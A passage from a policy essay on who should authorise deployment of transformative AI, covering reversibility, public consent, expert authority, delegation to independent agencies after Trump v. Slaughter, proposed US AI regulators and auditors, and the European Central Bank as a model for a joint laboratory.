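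But this gives the legislature control only over future decisions. As Money and Banking explains in its account of Tucker's principles, nobody else in government can reverse a decision that an independent agency makes within its remit. This hardly matters for interest rates, which the agency can soon change again. If an AI body approved a transformative system, the legislature could abolish the body the next day, but the system would already be in use.

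It makes sense to accept more risk when the damage can be repaired. Suppose the disaster is a seizure of power by a small group, rather than extinction, and society counts it as a loss of 10,000 units if it is permanent. With the earlier probabilities, deploying now adds an expected loss of 100 for a benefit of 30. If legislators could later undo nine-tenths of the damage, the expected loss would be only 10 and deployment would be worthwhile. If officials could rely on a later correction, their decision would have much lower stakes and would be easier to delegate to them.

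Delay is also irreversible for the people who die while waiting, as defenders of early deployment can point out. But after a delay, society can still choose to launch or keep waiting, and a disastrous launch may remove both options. Waiting can also produce information. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his models, the best choice at that point is to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than set a fixed date.

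A pause can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium might harden into a permanent ban, drive the work into secret military programmes, or leave behind an oppressive system of enforcement. Some of these dangers would make a later launch riskier than an earlier one. These dangers are reasons to limit a pause and review it openly, and they mean that a decision to wait also needs public justification.

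Staged deployment might restore some of the lost reversibility. A developer could keep the weights on its own machines, give a few hospitals access and stop if something went wrong. This would protect against some accidents, as long as the system hadn't already helped its developer build a successor or given somebody an advantage that would remain after it was switched off. A legislature would still need to vote before the first stage that couldn't be reliably reversed.

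### Has the public agreed?

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures published the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the Statement, lists about 134,000 signatures.

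Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, describes the proposed prohibition as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the statement also requires public buy-in, so a system would remain prohibited until the public wanted it, even if every scientist agreed it was safe. People might refuse because they didn't want to lose their work or be governed by the company that built the system, and safety tests wouldn't address those objections.

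The institute also published a poll of Americans. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as opposed to a race, but people who dislike the lack of regulation could still want their country to develop superintelligence first, and others may have had no opinion.

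*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a second campaign poll, from March 2026, in which 69% of 1,004 likely American voters supported a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigners ran both polls, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the results still give a developer little basis for claiming that the public has already agreed.

It is less clear what would count as agreement. If everyone exposed to the danger had to consent, one refusal would deny a cure to everybody else. A majority in a referendum is more workable, but it would leave out children, foreigners and people not yet born. A vote in the US Congress no more establishes the consent of somebody in Kenya than a ruling by an American panel of experts does. Rost cites researchers who argue that building superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity would be an impermissible imposition.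 Taken literally, this would rule out deployment by any existing institution, including elected ones.

Elections therefore can't supply the consent of everyone at risk, but they do let the citizens of one country remove the people who decide. Citizens have no such power over a developer or an insulated panel.

OpenAI agrees in principle that private companies should not settle this alone, and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI. But under its plan, the US government's testing centre could only evaluate a model and recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release. The developer would still decide whether to deploy, and could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Politicians would receive better information about the pace of AI, but the plan does not require them to approve a first transformative system.

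### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy": you might be correct, he writes, "but what makes you boss?" By this argument, even if a panel of experts knew better than anyone else when to deploy AI, that knowledge would not entitle them to decide.

His own example is a doctor, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from medical skill. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is therefore weak as a justification for launching superintelligence. A patient with heart disease who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life, but whoever launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would have refused. Bostrom acknowledges the difference between analysing the best launch date and having a right to impose it, and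 says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Estlund argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. He doesn't think authority requires everyone's consent, because most people have never consented to their own government. He also doesn't deny that some people know better than others, but even if the Pope knew God's will, that wouldn't justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a citizen could reasonably reject the claim that AI researchers have special insight into how much a future life is worth.

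In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund adds that highly educated people may share traits that distort their moral judgement in ways nobody has yet noticed. Some such traits are fairly easy to see among AI experts. Many have worked for AI developers, and some have devoted their careers to the belief that AI is either humanity's best hope or its greatest danger.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with this argument. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He also argued that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists with a power of review would. Estlund accepted this second point in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) and agreed that legitimate bosses can exist, but denied that knowing best makes them legitimate.

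Caplan's objection is strong where a majority is plainly wrong about a fact. It is much weaker where experts and the majority disagree about how to weigh the lives of the old against those of the young, because it is unclear what it would mean for the experts to know best. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. A first deployment of transformative AI would be an extreme case, since nobody has experience of one.

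The philosopher Joseph Raz offers another defence of expert authority. As Rost explains, Raz considers an authority legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. They don't need to follow its reasoning as long as they can judge its track record. This could justify obeying a body that had correctly classified hundreds of ordinary models, but there would be no record to judge for a first transformative deployment.

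Citizens would also have to pick the right experts. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* accepts an expert's authority only if it corrects a failing in the people who obey without exposing them to much the same problem again. People who can't tell whether an AI system is dangerous may be no better at telling which of two experts to believe when they disagree.

Estlund's theory nevertheless leaves room for unelected decision-makers. He compares democratic authority to that of a jury, whose verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong. A jury gets this authority from a procedure that everyone can accept and that does better than chance at finding the truth. Jurors are unelected, and although a judge instructs them on the law, nobody may order them to convict. But a jury decides only whether a defendant broke a law that others made. An insulated AI body could claim authority in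 the same way if it applied standards that a legislature had set.

### What a law can settle beforehand

The case against letting elected politicians decide is also strong. A minister might approve a model because its developer gives money to the party, or delay a rival developer's. Money and Banking quotes Tucker's remark that a boom in asset markets eases credit to "voters and donors", and AI companies could offer a government similar benefits. Legislatures are slow, and thousands of businesses can adopt a dangerous model before a committee holds its first hearing.

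Legislators don't have to judge every model themselves, however. They can settle the values in a law and leave officials to apply it, as the British arrangement does for inflation. This only works if the law is definite. Tucker contrasts a rule that banks must hold capital worth a stated percentage of their assets with a standard that their capital must be "adequate". A definite AI law might forbid the sale of any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, unless its safeguards stop a stated share of attempts in tests. A law that required "adequate safeguards" would leave the choice of values to officials.

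American legislators have often delegated power without setting clear goals, and Tucker writes in The Regulatory Review that Congress has powerful incentives to do so. He also argues that no neat line separates politics from administration, and that only politics can determine what counts as politics. *Reversing Delegation* (2022) finds that unelected bodies make policy choices with distributional consequences, not just technical decisions. A law passed in advance therefore can't remove every value judgement from an official's work, but it can make the remaining ones small enough to delegate.

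How far this defence of delegation succeeds depends on the class of decision.

| Class of decision | What a law could settle | What officials would decide | Does a prior law justify delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine release | The thresholds | Whether a model is below them | Yes |
| 2. Release above a threshold | Acceptable remaining risk, and how to treat doubtful results | Whether the safeguards are good enough | Mostly |
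| 3. First transformative deployment | Procedure and minimum tests | How to weigh catastrophe, future people, income and power | No |
| 4. Emergency halt | The grounds and a time limit | Whether the grounds exist now | Yes, for a temporary halt |

Routine releases leave officials with few choices about values, and a legislature can change the thresholds if it dislikes the results. Releases above a threshold are harder, because officials must decide how much doubt to tolerate unless the law sets the limit. The law should also not let officials decide whether to publish a dangerous model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

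The need for speed is a good reason to let officials order an emergency halt without waiting for the legislature. A mistaken halt usually causes some financial loss and inconvenience, and officials can lift it once they know more. If the system was already running hospitals or electricity grids, stopping it could kill people, so the law would need to specify how officials should treat such uses. After a few weeks, a halt becomes a policy about who may use the technology, so the legislature should then have to approve any extension.

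Legislators might also try to delegate a first transformative deployment by setting D at 5,000 units in law and leaving officials to do the arithmetic. In the earlier example, the officials would wait, because 5,000 is above 3,000. But legislators would be choosing the number years before they knew what the system could do, whom it might impoverish, or which government or company would control it. Tucker wants legislators to understand a mandate well enough to explain it to the public. He doubts that they could explain the equilibrium interest rate in a formula for monetary policy, and they would surely find it harder to explain why they counted the end of the world as a loss of 5,000 units. They could also amend a bad interest-rate formula after seeing its effects, but they might not get that chance with a first transformative deployment.

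Before a vote, experts could still publish their estimates of the benefits and the risk, and show that the decision depends on whether legislators put the harm from the disaster above or below 3,000 units. Tucker's principles already allow an agency to ask politicians for special approval when a specific case needs a political judgement. A law on AI could require this for any system that officials, or a sizeable minority of legislators, expected to be transformative.

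Officials might also have the power to delay the launch until their minimum tests were complete. An unlimited power to refuse, however, would let them decide how long the old and the sick must wait for the technology's benefits. If a refusal expired after, say, six months unless the legislature renewed it, officials could gain time for safety work without making that decision themselves.

A vote wouldn't guarantee a good decision. Legislators may panic, follow their party or misunderstand the evidence. Voters can usually respond by removing them at the next election, but that can't undo an irreversible launch. The public would therefore need access to the forecasts and objections before the vote, while its representatives could still refuse.

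## What AI oversight bodies have been proposed, and can US law make them independent?

A legislature could let officials classify ordinary models, judge their safeguards and order temporary halts if it first settled the main value choices. In 2026 American companies, lawyers and politicians proposed several bodies that might do this. Most would either have no power to stop a release or answer to a president who could dismiss their leaders. In June the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't protect the heads of ordinary federal agencies from dismissal.

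### Who could stop a release?

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) sketched something close to a traditional independent agency. Five commissioners would investigate AI companies, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He left open whether developers should have to wait for a licence. If they didn't, the commission would have to notice a dangerous model and act against it in time.

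In June, Anthropic proposed a stronger check: a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its deployment. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published eight days earlier, would not give the government's testing centre that power. The blueprint would also override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that if Congress did this before the federal testing methods existed, the state rules would disappear without a working replacement.

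Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an industry-funded standards body. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy a model in the United States. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

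The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Like OpenAI's blueprint, the bill would have overridden state laws.

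President Trump chose a lighter arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment rather than a legal penalty.

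| Proposal | Could it stop a release? | Who would be in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | In an emergency, and perhaps through licences | Five commissioners |
| Anthropic's testing regime | Yes | The federal government |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Yes | The federal government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Review would eventually be a condition of release | Independent experts under federal supervision |
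| OpenAI's blueprint | No | A testing centre in the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | No | The companies, with an overseer named by Trump |

### Who would pay?

Hassabis wants the industry to pay for its own regulator, and Sunstein thinks the law might require companies to do so. One reason for industry funding is that AI engineers are expensive. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the most detailed of these plans, estimates that a good one costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Industry funding would also keep politicians from using annual budgets to pressure the regulator.

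But a regulator that depends on companies for money may be reluctant to upset them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms selling investments paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

A study in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes how Esther Duflo and her colleagues compared two ways of auditing factories for pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically underreported it. When the researchers' scheme instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution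 fell.

OpenAI's blueprint would have each large developer hire its own auditor every year, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Thomas would fund the regulator through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in law, so that no single developer could threaten the regulator's income. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry money pay for shared testing equipment but not go to whoever defines what "safe" means. Each of these last two plans partly answers the objection that self-regulation failed in finance, but neither stops an evaluator from hoping for a well-paid job at a developer.

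### Examiners rather than rate-setters

Several of these proposals draw more on bank supervision than on independent monetary policy. Bank supervisors send examiners into individual firms to read confidential records and question staff. Thomas wants examiners to do much the same at AI developers, reviewing work from the choice of training data to the monitoring of a finished model. They would also test models that a developer used only internally. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, and the company could eventually appeal to a federal court.

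Some Democrats would copy banking more closely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* mentions proposals for a federal charter for AI firms, similar to a bank charter. A charter is permission to operate, so officials could attach conditions to the whole business instead of judging each product.

Many central banks both set interest rates and supervise banks, but the two jobs are different. A rate-setting committee makes one public decision that applies to everybody, and anyone can compare inflation with the target afterwards. An examiner makes many decisions about particular firms, often on evidence that the public never sees. Bailey found that lobbying is strongest in this kind of work, which is a good reason to insulate examiners. But the evidence that independence lowers inflation is little help in judging whether independent examiners make banks, or AI models, safer.

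Examination would suit AI in some ways. It could cover internal deployments that a review of product launches would miss. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that regulators should certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, because models change too quickly for a single test to remain valid. However, taking several months to agree on a remedy works only if the delay does little harm, and it would be too slow if the company has published dangerous weights.

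AI examiners would also have to keep more secrets than bank examiners do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. But a test of a frontier model might uncover a new way to break into foreign networks. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would attract spies. Tucker already objects that bank supervision requires the public to trust officials whose work it can't see, and AI supervision would require more of that trust.

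### Why the president can dismiss agency heads

Rebecca Slaughter was one of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. Commissioners had seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed her because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices upheld the dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

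Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one person, the president. He reasoned that a president needs help to carry out the laws, but voters can hold him responsible for his helpers only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 decision about the dismissal of a postmaster.

For 90 years, a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had protected the FTC's commissioners from being fired without cause. It treated their work as partly legislative and partly judicial, so they didn't count as the president's subordinates. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues on behalf of the United States. He considered all of this executive power, and the Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

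Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had relied on the old rule to create dozens of agencies whose independence it considered essential. Roberts answered that agencies that escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Tucker would welcome oversight by Congress, but not control through annual budgets.

Sunstein's commission would make rules, investigate companies and fine them, so its members would almost certainly have no more protection from removal than Slaughter had. The same is true of nearly any federal body that could forbid a release. Sunstein thinks Congress probably couldn't make his commission independent, though he doesn't rule it out.

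A footnote in *Slaughter* should concern anyone drafting an AI law, because when the Court has struck down protection from dismissal in earlier cases, it has tried to leave the rest of the agency intact. Suppose Congress trusted an AI commission to refuse any release because the president couldn't dismiss its five members. If a court then removed the protection but kept the commission, the president would gain control of a power that Congress might never have given him directly. Congress could try to prevent this by writing into the law that the commission's powers end if a court strikes down the protection.

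### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court refused to suspend a lower court's order that kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements in mortgage documents. Her 14-year term runs until 2038, and the law lets a president remove her only "for cause".

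The immediate reason was procedural, because Trump had announced on social media that Cook must resign, while the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Court also said that "cause" is a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could search a governor's past for any mistake and use it to replace the governor with somebody who would vote for lower interest rates.

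Cook could still lose her job. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true, and Trump can try again to fire her after giving her a proper chance to respond. Banking Dive reported that he promised "appropriate action immediately".

The majority reasoned that the Constitution allows the Fed's protection because the Fed continues a tradition of national banks whose directors did not answer to the president. The first Congress created one such bank in 1791, and a later Congress created another in 1816. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the first bank, wanted private directors because he thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit.

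Hamilton's argument resembles the modern argument about credible commitment. Roberts writes that Congress decided in the 1780s to "tie its own hands" over the creation of money. But the Court protected the Fed because early American politicians had applied this reasoning to central banks. It didn't extend that protection to every agency that might help a government keep a promise, so an AI commission could lose in court even if it addressed a worse commitment problem than the Fed does.

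Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the historical comparison in his dissent. He pointed out that the early banks didn't officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the Fed's designers had wanted to copy Germany's central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

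If such a loose historical parallel is enough for the Fed, defenders of another agency might hope to find one too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era examples when it considers other officials. But it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century body whose work resembled approving AI models.

### An AI agency like the Fed, or inside it

Congress could give an AI oversight body the Fed's long, staggered terms and separate income, but these wouldn't give its members the Fed's protection from dismissal. If the president can dismiss an official at any time, a 14-year term only limits how long the official may stay. Roberts makes this point about fixed terms in a footnote to *Cook*.

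Congress might therefore want to give the Fed itself power over AI. In another footnote, the Court said that by upholding the Fed with its present powers, it was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Court did not forbid such a law, because it had not been asked to rule on one. But whether a company may release a chatbot has little to do with the money supply, so a law giving the Fed that decision would probably face a strong challenge.

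The Fed would have a stronger legal case for overseeing AI where it affects the Fed's existing work, such as checking how a bank uses a model to approve loans. Even its present powers raise questions. The law firm Jones Day writes in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) that it remains unclear how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected from removal without cause.

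Giving the Fed authority over AI could also endanger monetary policy. If the Fed refused to let a developer deploy a model, the developer would have a strong incentive to argue in court that the governors had taken on executive work and so lost their protection from removal. The Fed might then have to defend its control of interest rates in a lawsuit about AI. That is a large risk to an institution that already works, and the AI decisions would go to people appointed for their knowledge of the economy.

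*Slaughter* leaves Congress one safer option. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and he distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. A protected AI body could therefore probably test models, publish forecasts and report to Congress, as long as it gave no orders to companies. It would suit a first transformative deployment (class 3), where elected representatives should decide and need advice the president can't suppress. It would be much less useful for an emergency halt (class 4), because it would have to persuade somebody else to act.

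So federal law roughly allows an oversight body to be protected if it only reports, but not if it makes decisions. This limit comes from the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't apply to Britain or the European Union, and it doesn't determine how American states may design their own agencies.

### Can private inspectors supply the independence?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, wants to move some of the independence outside government. He thinks events in 2026 have shown why this is needed. In February Anthropic refused some terms in a military contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign firms. He also announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. A federal court blocked these measures. The abrupt export order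 against Anthropic came in June.

Wilf-Townsend would have private auditing organisations do the routine safety testing, with a federal agency overseeing them. A president can't dismiss the head of a private organisation. If the government claimed that a model was too dangerous but kept its reasons secret, the auditors could also give the public a second expert opinion. His argument is also relevant to people who don't want less regulation. If a few AI companies became national champions, a president might do them favours in return for support, and independent auditors would make that harder to hide.

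Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, proposes a sharper division of work. Competing private organisations would measure what a model can do and how dangerous it is, and report the results to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also run tests. Elected or accountable officials would decide how to respond. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, so he has an interest in its success. But he is right that voters should be able to remove whoever decides how much risk is acceptable.

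His division between facts and politics is hard to maintain because the choice of scoring method can determine which side of a legal threshold a model falls on, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Competition between testers might reveal such choices, but if developers could pick their tester, it might also reward the one whose method suits them best.

Freedman's organisations would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence. But the Center would make that judgement, and its leaders answer to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. An administration could also accept a report's findings and do nothing. Private measurement would usefully make political interference more visible, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the executive the power to stop a model.

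Thomas goes further, because the private body he proposes would write and enforce the rules itself. Independent governors would outnumber those elected by the industry by two or three, and would need support from both groups of governors to join the board. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. FINRA's board is similar, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

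However, American law limits how much public power Congress can give to private organisations. As Thomas explains, the private body's rules could take effect only with a government agency's approval, and some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to rewrite them. The agency would also hear appeals and approve the body's budget. Under *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the agency's head, so he could still influence the private body through the agency. Thomas would limit this influence by requiring the agency to give reasons, consult the public and accept judicial review.

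Judges may treat a body as part of the government even if the law calls it private. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, as a nonprofit corporation. In a 2010 case that *Slaughter* relies on, the Court treated the board's members as federal officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own, so it has a better chance of being treated as private. But the more its decisions resembled government orders, the more easily a developer could challenge its independence.

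Some states have tried a smaller version of the idea. In July Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for approved verification organisations. These laws should show whether there are enough good auditors before anyone gives them more authority.

### Standards without an agency

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Berkeley law professor Gadinis took this as a warning about any federal regulator, since its head would work for that president (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He would have an independent board write the standards and professional auditors check compliance.

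He bases this on how international accounting standards are set. In 1973 accountants' organisations set up a committee in London to write the standards. They ran it themselves until the SEC refused to recognise its standards without reform. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms and received salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over appointments to the board but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

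The example shows that experts can write rules for many countries without taking instructions from any one government, but that they relied heavily on a government to reach that position. The committee's reform took more than 25 years and came after pressure from the SEC, a public agency with power over companies' access to investors. AI developers might not wait that long. After *Slaughter*, an agency willing to apply such pressure would also depend on the president's support.

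Accounting standards also do a different job from rules on releasing AI models. An accounting standard specifies how a company reports its profit, and investors decide whether the profit is good enough. Writing a standard for when a developer may release a model would require deciding how much danger other people should accept. Gadinis's board could usefully define how to run and report a test, while a legislature set the level of risk that the test has to rule out.

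### A promise from the president

Sunstein suggests that if Congress can't protect his commissioners from dismissal, the president could give them some independence by publicly promising to dismiss them only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still be important.

Britain's experience offers some support for this, because expected inflation fell in 1997 before Parliament had written the Bank of England's independence into law. But Parliament was able to pass such a law, and the US Congress now can't pass one for an AI commission. The president would be most tempted to break the promise when it mattered, such as when commissioners refused to approve a model he wanted released before an election, and his successor would not have made the promise.

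The promise would work better if breaking it had bad consequences for the president. If a president dismissed a Fed governor without good reason, the government's borrowing costs might rise within hours. But investors might welcome the dismissal of an AI commissioner if they expected her replacement to approve more models.

### Congress after the midterms

In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). An earlier framework by the same two senators proposed that an independent oversight body issue licences, but *Slaughter* would now be an obstacle to that body's independence.

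Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all 56 agreed, they would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto by Trump. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that both parties have bills requiring developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models.

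Democrats haven't yet agreed on how to proceed. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI. Some future committee chairs would rather have their own committees handle the subject. House Democrats have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. *Slaughter* doesn't prevent such requests, because gathering information is part of Congress's own work.

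Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate's commerce committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. The National Law Review reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the standards. The auditors could be outside the president's control, but the officials who wrote the standards would not be, because the institute is part of the Commerce Department.

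## How could a joint international AI laboratory divide the decision?

*Trump v. Slaughter* limits how Congress can protect American officials from dismissal. Governments could instead insulate decisions about AI by founding a joint laboratory under a treaty that protects its officials, though American courts might still have to decide whether the laboratory's rulings could bind a company in the United States. The member states would own and govern the laboratory together. Because it would train frontier models itself, they would have to agree on who may deploy those models. The best working example of states sharing insulated power is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro.

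### How states share the European Central Bank

The EU's treaties give the ECB control of monetary policy and leave most other economic policy to national governments. The bank's primary objective is price stability. Iversen reports in *The European Central Bank and the European Macroeconomic Constitution* that the legal scholar Tuori counts a narrow mandate "excluding political value judgements" among the principles behind this design.

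*On the institutional independence of the European Central Bank* quotes Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which neither the bank nor any member of its decision-making bodies may "seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, national governments or "any other body". A governor who asks a minister for instructions therefore breaks the treaty, even if the minister never offered any.

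The ECB's governing council consists of its six executive board members and the heads of the national central banks. They vote as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Because the council is large, the national governors take turns voting, and even Germany's regularly goes without a vote. Votes are weighted by countries' shares in the bank only on a few questions about its own finances, such as how to distribute profits. In 2012 Jens Weidmann, the head of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, opposed a plan to buy the bonds of governments in financial trouble. His colleagues outvoted him, although the Bundesbank is the ECB's largest shareholder.

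The treaty also protects national governors from their own governments. When Latvia suspended its central bank governor during a bribery investigation, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2019 because Latvia hadn't produced enough evidence of misconduct.

Changing the mandate of the European Central Bank (ECB) normally requires all 27 EU countries to ratify a new treaty, including the six that don't use the euro. Critics often complain that the ECB answers to nobody, but Van der Sluis (2025) replies that this low accountability is the result of a democratic decision. The countries did agree to it, but a voter who regrets that decision today would need the other 26 countries to consent to reversing it.

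### Where does the mandate end?

Lastra points out that when nobody may instruct a central bank, the limits of its mandate determine what it may do. In 2020 two courts disagreed about the limits of the ECB's mandate.

The ECB began a large programme of buying government bonds in March 2015 to raise inflation to just under 2%. By November 2019 it had bought almost €2.1 trillion of them. Several people in Germany complained to the country's constitutional court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the programme was within the ECB's mandate. On 5 May 2020 the German judges decided by seven votes to one that it was outside the mandate, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020).

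*ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives the German Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning. The purchases made borrowing cheaper for governments, reduced savers' income and kept some unviable companies in business. The judges held that the ECB should have weighed these effects against the benefit for inflation, and found no evidence that it had. They called the EU court's review of this point "not comprehensible" and refused to follow it. But they did not find that the ECB had illegally financed governments, and left open whether the purchases would be proportionate once the ECB had explained itself.

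The German court had no power over the ECB, so it ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part in the programme after three months unless the ECB's council showed that it had weighed the effects. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records the EU court's answer that it alone could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law. The ECB also pointed to the 2018 ruling, according to OSW (2020). But the ECB let the German government and parliament see documents about its reasoning. Parliament accepted them in July, and the purchases continued.

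The ruling shows how hard it is to keep values out of a narrow mandate. The designers of the euro wanted the European Central Bank to avoid political judgements, but the German court required it to weigh its inflation target against the interests of savers, tenants and shareholders. Any €2 trillion programme affects all these people, whatever its legal purpose.

A joint laboratory could face a similar dispute. Suppose its treaty let officials judge safety but left employment policy to the member states. If the officials approved a safe model that put a million people out of work, a national court might decide that they had made employment policy. The court couldn't give orders to the laboratory, but it could tell a data centre in its own country to stop running the model.

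### What supports such power without a single legislature?

An ordinary central bank law leaves the final say with the legislature that passed it. In a 2021 essay, Tucker argues that the more firmly a constitution or treaty entrenches an agency, the more it matters that politicians have a workable way to amend it. Otherwise change comes from judges, who are also unelected, reinterpreting the text. The German case fits this worry well, because voters had no practical way to clarify the ECB's mandate and two courts fought over it instead.

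Tucker therefore thinks that an agency's power should depend on how entrenched it is. Tucker (2020) finds a principled case for giving the ECB a "specially tight" mandate, but also recognises that the ECB has in practice become the euro area's emergency economic authority. In 2018 he called it an "accidental political sovereign", according to the Frankfurt research institute SAFE (2018). When a crisis needs a quick response and the governments can't agree on one, the bank may be the only institution able to act.

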